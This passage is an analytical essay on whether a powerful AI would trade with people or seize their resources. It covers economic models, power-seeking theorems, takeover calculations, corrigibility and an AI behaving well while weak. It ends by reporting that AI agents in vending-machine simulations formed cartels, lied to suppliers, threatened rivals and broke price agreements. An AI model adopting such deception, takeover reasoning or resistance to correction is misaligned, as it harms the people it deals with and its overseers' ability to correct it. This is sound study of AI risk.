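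The cost C matters most to an impatient AI, but it gives any AI a reason to bargain. An AI that wanted the land would pay up to C to get it without a fight. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney apply similar reasoning to the American frontier. White settlers mostly negotiated for land at first, and war became more common once a standing army made fighting cheaper for them.

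But a bargain is useful only if the stronger side keeps it. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

### Four ways a superintelligence might hold back

Some economists think self-interest would restrain a superintelligence more than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Henry Thompson models an AI that wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc, which people own. He makes the people's position worse in four steps and argues that they can avoid catastrophe even at the last step.

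At first, people can punish theft by fining the AI, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would rather steal than trade, but would rather trade than steal and be punished. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft. They will do so if the theft would hurt them more than punishing it would.

The weakest assumption here is that people can see what the AI has done. Suppose it takes $5,000 from each of a million people, and it would cost $10,000 to investigate and punish each theft. No victim would pursue a case alone, and the AI would keep $5 billion. The victims could easily afford a joint case, but they would first have to know that the same AI had robbed all of them.

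Thompson's next AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The local AI can steal everything, which brings in S in the first year and only s in each later year because people have left. Or it can take a moderate share, M, every year. It takes the moderate share if

δ ≥ (S − M)/(S − s)

If S is 10, M is 6 and s is 2, a δ of 0.5 is enough, so even an impatient AI holds back. People lose some of their zinc every year but keep enough to make staying worthwhile.

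For this to work, people have to be able to leave, and the rivals must not agree to send them back. Zinc miners can move, but they can't take the mine with them. Human lords have often tried to stop their workers from leaving. After the Black Death made workers scarce, the English Parliament limited wages and movement in 1351, but landlords who needed workers often broke the rules. Russian landlords had more success. A law of 1649 let them recover runaway peasants however long ago they had fled, and serfdom lasted until 1861. AIs that were good at making and enforcing agreements might keep people from leaving, as the Russian landlords did.

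In the third case, there is a single AI and people have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who settles and rules a territory has a reason to leave people enough to keep working. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that s is now low because people stop producing rather than because they leave. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

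But the AI must also have no better way to get zinc than from people. If robots could use the same mines to produce 8 a year, s would be 8, and the AI would choose between getting 6 every year and getting 10 once, then 8 every year after. It would take everything, whatever its δ. In a footnote, Thompson says people would keep a comparative advantage in making zinc, but this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the resources people use.

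Even if the AI holds back, people are not free. In this case and the one before it, the AI never trades, because taking a share always gets it more than buying would. In the third case people also can't leave or refuse, so the AI controls them in the full sense. Thompson accepts that the AI might even enslave them, but argues that it would then provide food, education and healthcare if these made them more productive.

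Caribbean sugar planters also had a financial interest in their slaves' health. Ships brought about 2.3 million enslaved Africans to Britain's Caribbean colonies, yet the enslaved population was below 700,000 when Britain abolished slavery in 1834, partly because for much of this time planters found it cheaper to buy new workers than to keep the existing ones healthy enough to raise families. An AI that could build robots cheaply would have even less reason to look after its human workers.

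Thompson also warns against making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a way to stop them from seeking power. In his model, a short-sighted AI is the most likely to take everything. But his warning depends on people remaining useful to the AI. If it can use the land without them, a patient AI has more reason to take it than a short-sighted one.

In the last case, a strong AI has only one chance to deal with people and no interest in their future. If people produce a large surplus, the AI will steal it. They can avoid this by producing only enough for themselves and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI agrees if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Suppose the extra output is zinc worth 10 to the AI on delivery, and the AI could get 8 by ignoring people and doing something else. It then has to value later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate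 delivery. If it is less patient than that, it leaves people alone and they stay poor.

Thompson took this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule. People there who lived near bandits kept little worth stealing and got the bandits to pay in advance for goods to be delivered later. But the model leaves out forced labor, which was later used in the region. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled from 1885 to 1908, company agents took hostages to make villagers collect rubber. Although an AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, it may be able to force people to make them.

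The threat to produce nothing extra is also hard to believe. More than half of the world's people live in cities and eat food that others grow to sell. If farmers grew only enough for themselves, most city dwellers would starve.

Thompson concludes from his four cases that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. His model does not include a patient AI that has a better use for what people live on, and such an AI could be just as dangerous.

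### Property rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a fight by making peaceful trade more valuable to both sides. They are mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great damage but could not be sure of winning. At present such an AI would be the property of a company, which could delete it or change its goals. That would give the AI a reason to resist, and the government would probably take the company's side.

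They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or leave it alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. The threat of punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose. The same problem could undermine the punishments in Thompson's first case.

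They also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose this right made companies treat the AI better, so that obeying gave it 1,500 and left people with 3,500. It would then prefer obeying to a fight worth 1,000. But if a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, and people would want at least the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, for a total of 4,000, which is more than the 3,999 available. The right would also cost people money, so the AI would expect them to abolish it eventually.

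Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. It could not enforce a contract not to attack, since the winner could destroy the courts. The AI would also need the right to keep what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. If each contract is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 contracts bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would.

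Salib and Goldstein do not want to give AIs every right people have. They think rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities would probably make people less safe, because an AI could use them to gain strength quickly or in secret. They leave open whether AIs should have political rights.

Their calculation of 1,667 contracts ignores discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more contracts are needed. But if the AI discounts steeply enough, no number of contracts is enough. With a discount factor δ from one contract to the next, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI with a contract every day could discount the following year by nearly 20% and still prefer trade. With one contract a year, a 0.1% annual chance that people will shut it down would be enough to make it prefer an attack. The numbers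 are only illustrative, but they show that trade has to be frequent or very valuable for an AI to prefer it to a large prize.

Even with trade, either side might also attack out of fear. If each side expects the other to trade, neither gains by attacking. But an AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, and the same is true of people who expect the AI to attack. So the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. People could also repeal the rights, and an AI would have to take that into account.

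Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's most important customers. And in these cases, neither side could replace the other's workers with machines, as an AI might.

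A more serious objection is that an AI with property rights, like a successful A-corp, could grow very rich and buy power stations, robots and chip factories. People would then be less useful to it, and a later attack would be easier. People who saw this coming might want to attack first. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger when they discuss the right not to be deleted, but they think contract rights avoid it because both sides gain. That is too optimistic if the AI gains much faster than people do. Heavy taxes could slow the AI's gains, but they would also make trade less valuable to it.

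### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader case for law much earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values and more about whether they share their laws. He compared this to choosing a country to move to. A sensible person would look for useful work, good things to buy and little risk of being robbed or killed, rather than read surveys of the residents' values.

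Once robots are far more capable than people, people are better compared to a pensioner choosing a country to retire to. She has few skills to sell, but she can live well on her savings if the law protects them. Hanson thinks that people could have a long and comfortable retirement among the robots if the robots keep the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves. Robots that robbed people would then weaken a law they also relied on.

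Laws can protect some people's property without protecting everyone's. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, to leave their homes on the West Coast. Many lost farms and businesses, while other Americans' property remained secure. AIs could similarly exclude humans from the protection of property laws, and humans would be easy to distinguish from machines.

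An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might hesitate to take people's property. It would not want a rule that let the strong take from the weak, and it might defend human property to protect its own. Pensioners benefit from something similar, because most workers expect to retire. But no AI will become human, so AIs could still agree to protect obsolete machines without protecting people.

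One reader of Hanson's post objected that engineers who could make robots obey the law could give them other good values too. Hanson could reply that people would find it easier to agree on laws than on values. Another reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and doubted that a fair market could survive under a single dominant power. This second objection is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, which relies on AIs needing protection from one another. An AI that had defeated or bought all its rivals would no longer need a law to keep the peace with them.

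## How benign, indifferent and malign goals change the risk

An AI with no rivals left to fear would hold back only if its own goals gave it a reason to. Whether those goals are benign, indifferent or malign is only part of the answer. It also matters whether the AI can ever have enough, and whether it follows its own judgement or somebody else's. Five kinds of AI are worth comparing:

| Kind of AI | Does it want money? | Does it want control over people? | What would restrain it? |
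|---|---|---|---|
| Malign | Yes, to pay for harming or ruling people | Yes, for its own sake | Only someone strong enough to stop it |
| Indifferent, with an open-ended goal | Yes, without limit | Only while people are useful or dangerous to it | The risk of failure, or a better deal from trade |
| Satiable | Yes, until it has enough | Rarely, unless control is almost free | Already having nearly all it wants |
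| Obedient | Only if its owner does | Only if its owner does | Its owner, and whoever can restrain the owner |
| Benevolent, but acting on its own judgement | Yes, to pay for good works | Sometimes, to protect people from each other or from themselves | Respect for consent, and doubts about its own judgement |

These kinds of goals can overlap. An indifferent goal can be satiable, such as proving one theorem and then stopping, or insatiable, such as calculating the decimals of pi.

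A malign AI might keep people alive in order to rule them or make them suffer, so they could not protect themselves by being useful to it. But few possible goals mention people at all, and even the writers who fear AI most do not base their case on it hating anyone. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's companion website, describes the danger from an AI with strange goals: "The issue is not malice, but indifference."

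### Why almost any open-ended goal makes money useful

The same page compares AIs to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. Bostrom's term for this, instrumental convergence, covers anything that makes success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Money fits this description very well because it would help Omohundro's chess robot, an AI whose goal is to protect whales and one whose goal is to hurt people. An AI with an open-ended goal, where more is always better, would always have something else to buy.

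Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such things. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and disastrously lose control.

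Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Thorstad, for example, says money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to get his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would find it unappealing. Money's usefulness therefore gives an AI one reason to want it, but other reasons may matter more to the AI.

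### What the theorems assume

Several researchers have tried to prove that AIs would seek power. The most influential result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and money is one of their examples. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent's reward depends on which state it is in. The agent gives less weight to later rewards and always acts optimally to get them.

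Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Being off is best in 6 of them, and one of the rooms is best in the other 18. If we knew nothing about the robot's rewards, we should bet three to one that it would rather stay on. The theorem generalises this. If one choice keeps open, in a precise sense, at least as many possibilities as another, then at least as many assignments of rewards favour it as favour the other.

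Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They make no claim about when AI might start seeking power on a large scale.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown, which is far less than disempowering humanity. An agent that wanted to save the whales, for example, could avoid shutdown to keep its options open.

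Another objection is that small changes to the model can reverse its prediction. Suppose that instead of switching off, the robot can enter a "Dreamland" of 1,000 harmless states, such as counting sheep, which it can never leave. If we again assign different rewards at random, one of the dreams is best in 1,000 cases out of 1,003. We should then expect nearly every robot to enter Dreamland, which would easily solve the whole problem. If that seems absurd, because a sensible robot would treat all the dreams as much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

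Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, and we learn little about which goals it was likely to get by shuffling them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on these two outcomes doesn't show that he could easily have grown up with the opposite preference. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but most cars work, because engineers don't arrange the parts at random. The objection is strong if training gives AIs roughly the goals their designers intend, but weak otherwise.

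In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow doubts that an AI would seek power even if its desires were random. He finds that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance, protect its present desires and keep its options open. But disempowering people might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to deal with. One reader objected that none of Gallow's models includes a choice like getting resources now to use later, which is the main concern of instrumental convergence.

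In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is right in the idea. He assumes a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximises the expected value of the outcome. Its values are random, meaning that they favour no outcome in advance and that any set of values is possible except indifference between all the outcomes.

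Tarsney proves that if one option lets such an agent do everything that another would and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If that option improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that might be, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some loss or risk to get it. Extra money comes close to being such an option, although Tarsney warns that treating money as useful for every possible end is an idealisation.

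Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and for these he proves that we can't say which option an agent would probably choose without knowing more about its goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half and gives the others one-sixth each. An agent that is easy to please, with three good outcomes and one terrible one, prefers A because it guarantees a good outcome. An agent that is hard to please, with one good outcome and three bad ones, prefers B because its chance of the good outcome is a half, compared with a third under A.

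The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want this, unless it already expected to do very well or had to give up a great deal to get it. If AIs instead live in a world of many competing powers, as people do now, he thinks instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting how they will behave.

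So the theorems give good support to the claim that an AI with open-ended goals would want money, but they do not show that it would want control over people.

### When an AI would try to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what has to be true of a particular AI before it tries to seize power. He lists three groups of conditions:

- Agency: the AI makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them, and considers seizing power as one of its options.
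- Motivation: it cares about results in the world, over a period long enough to get power and use it.
- Incentives: seizing power looks better to it, overall, than the best alternative.

An AI that has ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to steal extra computing power and use it. Bales similarly compares an AI that has one minute to say whether to make a particular trade with an AI that has to make as much money as possible, with no deadline. The second has far more reason to seek power. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet the first two conditions, because such AIs would be useful. His examples of tasks that need a fairly long view include helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio, so AIs whose job is to make money may be especially likely to meet the conditions.

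He thinks the incentives are much less clear. An employee could hack into her company's payment system, take about $10 million and go on the run, with a 50% chance of success. Her decision also depends on how much she wants the money (A), how much she minds lying and stealing (I), how bad it would be to fail (F), and how satisfied she is with her present life (S). If p is her chance of success, she steals if

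p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Suppose A is 100, I is 30, F is 200 and S is 20. With a 50% chance of success, stealing is worth −65, so she keeps her job. If she becomes such a good hacker that she would succeed 99% of the time, stealing is worth about 67, so she steals. Her values haven't changed, but the risk of failure is now too small to deter her.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for an AI takeover depends heavily on this effect. That case assumes an AI that could take over so easily, and in so many ways, that it hardly has to consider failure. If it has a rule against lying or killing, it can probably find a way to take over without doing anything it counts as either. Even a trivial goal might then be enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it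 can keep checking that it has made one.

A small drawback could change the result. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with her family. She would not leave home for a month to conquer the world to be a little surer of the paperclip. Power may also be worth less than it seems, for example if the only way to take over a flourishing kingdom is to destroy it with nuclear weapons. A reader commenting on the same essay was more pessimistic, guessing that AIs would see almost no value in the best peaceful alternative. In that case S is close to zero, and only scruples and the fear of failure would hold an AI back. Trade could raise S if people had something the AI wanted.

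Even an AI that seized power might not want to control people. Bales says it would have two reasons to do so, to use their labour and to stop them from threatening it. A weak AI can't control people, and a very strong one may not need their work or fear their resistance. Control therefore makes sense only for AIs in between, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". AIs might pass through this zone as they improve, or the zone might not exist, if any AI able to control people no longer had a use for them. An AI above the zone could still ruin people without controlling them, by taking what they live on, as Yudkowsky fears.

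### How the shape of a goal changes the gamble

Suppose an AI has wealth of 1 and could attempt a takeover that would leave it with 1,000 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If it values wealth in direct proportion to the amount, it attempts the takeover whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%.

Now suppose it is satiable, and values wealth w at 1 − e^(−w). This value never rises above 1, and a wealth of 1 already provides about 0.63. The AI gambles only if

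p(1 − e^(−1000)) > 1 − e^(−1)

which means that its chance of success, p, has to be above about 63%.

The table adds a richer AI, with wealth of 5, and an AI whose goal has no value to it until its wealth reaches at least 100.

| How the AI values wealth | It gambles with wealth of 1 if p is above | It gambles with wealth of 5 if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.1% | 0.5% |
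| 1 − e^(−w) | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0 below 100, and 1 from 100 upwards | 0% | 0% |

An AI that values wealth in proportion to its amount is dangerous even if its attempts to gain control would nearly always fail. If a thousand such AIs each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, they would all try, and the chance that at least one would succeed is about 86%. People would probably see many failed attempts first, which would give them some warning.

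Satiable goals are much safer, but only if the AI has enough. If a government froze 90% of a satiable AI's wealth of 1, leaving it with 0.1, the AI would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 9.5%. Freezing the money might still be right, since it could also make a takeover harder, but it would remove much of the AI's reason to behave. A goal with a high minimum is worse still, because an AI that falls short of the minimum loses nothing if its attempt fails.

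Satiability also gives little protection if a takeover is almost certain to work. Even the satiable AI with wealth of 5 would attempt a takeover with a 99.9% chance of success to gain less than 1%. The AI that keeps checking its paperclip poses the same problem.

These AIs care only about their own wealth. Suppose the AI that values wealth in proportion also cares somewhat about people, and counts the harm from attempting a takeover as a loss of 200, whether or not it succeeds. It then gambles only if its chance of success is above 20.1%. If it counts the harm as a loss of 1,000, it never gambles. But if the prize grows from 1,000 to a million and the loss is still 1,000, it gambles whenever its chance is above about 0.1%.

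Thorstad thinks a catastrophe would require an AI with one of two kinds of bad goal. The AI might give far too little weight to people losing control, or value something else so much that enough of it outweighs any harm to people. A smaller mistake, such as caring slightly too much about how much green tea people drink, would not be enough.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described how a well-meant instruction could lead to catastrophe. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everybody tumours so that it can test millions of drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems that understand morality this well are unlikely to make such a mistake. But an AI can understand what people want without sharing their goals, and an answer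 in a chat is weak evidence of what an AI would do with real money and power.

### When kindness leads to control

Even an AI that cared a great deal about people could always have a use for more money. The best charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. If an AI could do the same on a larger scale, every extra billion dollars would save about 200,000 lives. An AI that counted every life equally would value twice as much money about twice as highly, so it might take a large gamble for a small chance of saving many more people. It would also count the people who might die in the attempt, but it would be deciding for everyone else whether to take the risk.

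Someone who means well can use money to control people without seizing power. In 1914 the Ford Motor Company roughly doubled its workers' pay to $5 a day, but it gave the full amount only to those whose private lives it approved of. Inspectors from its Sociological Department visited workers' homes and asked about drinking, savings, marriage and housekeeping. A worker who failed got about half as much, and could lose his job if he did not reform within six months. Henry Ford wanted reliable workers, but he also seems to have believed that he was improving their lives. Workers could leave, though few other employers would pay them as much.

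A rich and benevolent AI could go much further. Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, so the AI might buy and close every large cigarette company. It might refuse to sell sugary drinks in its shops, or lend money only to people who exercised. Many people would live longer, including some who had wanted to quit smoking. But others know the risks and would rather choose for themselves.

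Pettit's objection would apply even if the AI were right about cigarettes, and even if it never interfered with anyone. People with a kind master depend on his kindness lasting. They have to watch his mood and be careful not to annoy him, and they have no remedy if he changes his mind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this view to AI in his article "Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master".

One reply is that welfare matters more than freedom. A patient with a fatal disease might reasonably prefer a kind master who can cure her to a free society that can't. Some people also deny that unused power takes anything away from anyone. Bales takes the middle position that power that benefits people can still be domination, but the benefits may outweigh the harm. But somebody has to weigh them, and a powerful AI that trusted its own judgement would be doing so for everyone. It would have to decide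 whose welfare counted, for example when a dam that would provide electricity to millions would flood the homes of thousands.

Another reply is that people could consent to an AI's power. The basketball coach in Bales's example does not dominate the players, partly because they have agreed to let him make decisions. People could similarly vote to put an AI in charge of hospitals or the economy. But a majority can't consent for people who voted against it or haven't been born yet. An AI more persuasive than any human could also talk people into consenting. And by Emerson's rule, people who agreed when they had good alternatives would become more dependent as those alternatives disappeared, so their original consent would be weaker evidence that they still agreed.

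The best reply is that people may be able to take the power back, since Pettit objects only to unchecked power. A patient lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation, but she can choose a different surgeon next time, and a court can punish him for abusing her trust. An AI with great power might be acceptable on similar terms. But a legal right to dismiss the AI, like a government's power to seize a company, would be of little use if nobody else could run the power stations it controlled.

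A benevolent AI could reduce its control over people if it valued their independence as well as their health. It could train human managers, sell some of its power stations to competitors, or give a court the keys to its accounts. Bales suggests that AIs might set up institutions to limit their own power over people. An AI that believed it always knew best would see little reason to do so.

### Accepting correction

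AI researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction, meaning that it neither resists nor tries to deceive people when they switch it off, change its goals or take back its money. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes AI systems that would not try to keep their power when people tried to stop them.

Corrigibility is a separate property from kindness. Suppose a kind AI is 90% sure that a plan will help people, and people tell it to stop. It knows that they object to 20% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Their objection lowers its confidence to

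(0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

If a good plan would help as much as a bad one would hurt, a kind AI that is confident in its plan expects more good than harm, so kindness alone gives it a reason to continue when people tell it to stop. A corrigible AI would stop anyway. Its confidence may be mistaken, so people need to be able to stop it even when it is sure it is right.

An AI could also be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, without being kind. An AI that cared only about the decimals of pi, but always stopped when people told it to, would be safer in one way than a benevolent AI that didn't stop. But its safety would depend on who could give the order, because an AI that accepted any correction from its owner would also accept a bad owner's aims.

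Instrumental convergence makes corrigibility hard to combine with an open-ended goal. For example, an AI whose goal is to calculate decimals can't calculate more once people have switched it off. One proposal is to make the AI indifferent to being switched off, by giving it the same score for being off as it would have expected from carrying on. It would then have no reason to resist, but it would also have no reason to report a broken switch or to build a switch into other AIs it designed. If it scored higher for being off than for carrying on, it might misbehave so that people would switch it off.

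The claim that an AI would resist new goals is more controversial. An AI that wants to calculate decimals of pi seems to have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would calculate fewer of them. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI could let people change its goals without being irrational. But it could still choose to resist, so its designers could not rely on rationality alone to make it accept correction.

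### Good behaviour while weak

People could more easily decide how much money and power to give an AI if they knew which of the five kinds it was. Good conduct in business would not prove that it was benign, because a malign or indifferent AI would also have a reason to pay its debts while it was weak. Thorstad notes that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing its plans.

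Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that an AI is benign, a 10% chance that it is dangerous and impatient, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and patient. The impatient kind cheats in one deal in twenty, while the benign and patient kinds never cheat while they are weak. After 100 honest deals, people can almost rule out the impatient kind, which would have had only a 0.6% chance of never cheating. The chance that the AI is benign rises from 80% to about 89%. Further honest deals can hardly raise it, because the patient kind would make them too.

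Human fraud can also look honest for a long time. For decades, Bernard Madoff paid clients who asked for their money, and these payments helped persuade others to invest, until his scheme collapsed in 2008.

An AI's past conduct can mislead people even if it isn't hiding a plan. In the takeover gamble, an AI that values wealth in proportion to its amount does nothing while its chance of success is 0.05%. If better technology or more money raises that chance to 0.2%, it attacks. Its goal hasn't changed, and it may have been truthful until then.

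Researchers could try to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, but Thorstad notes that even current systems are hard to interpret. They could also offer the AI a fake chance to seize money or power and see whether it takes it. A refusal would be good evidence only if the AI believed the chance was real.

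## How present AI agents use economic leverage

Andon Labs, which helped run Anthropic's office shop, also runs simulated businesses in which an AI can lie, form a cartel or gain leverage over its competitors. Several models released in 2026 did all three, although the instructions Andon and Anthropic have published don't mention such tactics. The competitors were other AIs and the customers were imaginary, so these tests provide little evidence about whether an AI could control people. They provide better evidence about whether an AI that has to make money will seek leverage to do so.

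### Two tests with vending machines

In Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers by email, haggles, orders stock, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries arrive late or never. According to the website Claude World, the agent has to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". The score is the balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

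The models are not yet very good at this. *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, less than a fifth of that.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes the instructions, which direct each agent to outperform the others and "maximize your profits relative to theirs". After a year, "only the most profitable agents ...", and the rest face shutdown.

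### Cartels and threats

Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, organised a cartel in the Arena. According to Claude World, it got all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The technology site Futurism reports that the model also exploited rivals that ran short of stock. In the single-agent test, it told a supplier that it was a loyal, exclusive customer while ordering from others, and got a 40% discount. Its average balance in that test was just over $8,000, compared with $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro.

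An early version of Mythos Preview was more aggressive than its opponents, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off its supply. It also knowingly kept a duplicate delivery that the supplier had not billed. The other two models did neither.

The model's attempt to control its rival's prices is a very small example of Hirschman's influence effect, since the model first made itself useful as a supplier and then threatened to stop supplying. Anthropic does not report whether the competitor gave in. By Emerson's rule, the threat should have been fairly weak, because every agent could email other suppliers and the rival may have risked losing only a convenient wholesaler.

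Andon did not get to test the final version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic expected to behave at least a little better. In the same report, Anthropic called the final model its best-aligned so far "by essentially all available measures", meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company wanted. But Anthropic admitted that it had done little testing of long contests between agents with opposing interests. A model can therefore do very well in ordinary safety tests before anyone has checked how it treats a competitor.

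Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and that Andon found no other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. In one run, the model considered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", concluded that the rules allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Andon counts these threats as part of price-fixing, but they are also attempts to control rivals' behaviour.

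Opus 4.8 earned less mainly because of incompetence, not because it was more honest. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It also often left its machine nearly empty and refused to cut the price of a Coke that nobody was buying. Honesty may have hurt it in haggling, since Opus 4.7 was willing to lie to suppliers and got prices about half as high.

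Andon was also unimpressed by the reasons Opus 4.8 gave when it did behave well. It tended to write that colluding was risky or probably against the rules, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. A model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour. But if fear of punishment did restrain Opus 4.8, the restraint would weaken as the risk of punishment fell, as with Carlsmith's employee who starts stealing once she becomes a good enough hacker.

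Fable 5, released in June, went back to the earlier tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model's plan to sell wholesale to a competitor and lock that competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

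Fable 5 often recognised that it was doing something wrong. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The news site NeuronFeed describes another case in which the model refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching prices without an agreement is generally legal in the United States, so a human manager who had taken legal advice might have done the same.

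Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. A simpler explanation is that fraud is a more familiar crime than price-fixing, and that the model's training contained many more examples of refusing it.

Aggressive tactics did not reliably win. Fable 5 finished last in those five Arena runs, and GPT-5.5, which refused to collude, finished first. GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7 in April with "clean tactics", according to a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reported in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman was praising his own company's product, but he cited Andon's results.

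### The July contest

OpenAI's next entrant, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less scrupulous. In July it competed with Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that the others were AIs, but they used human names and did not know which model was behind each name. At the start, according to TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

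The trade magazine Vending Times gives the number of agreements each model broke, and the Japanese site TechFeed gives the final balances:

| Model | Final balance in the Arena | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 |

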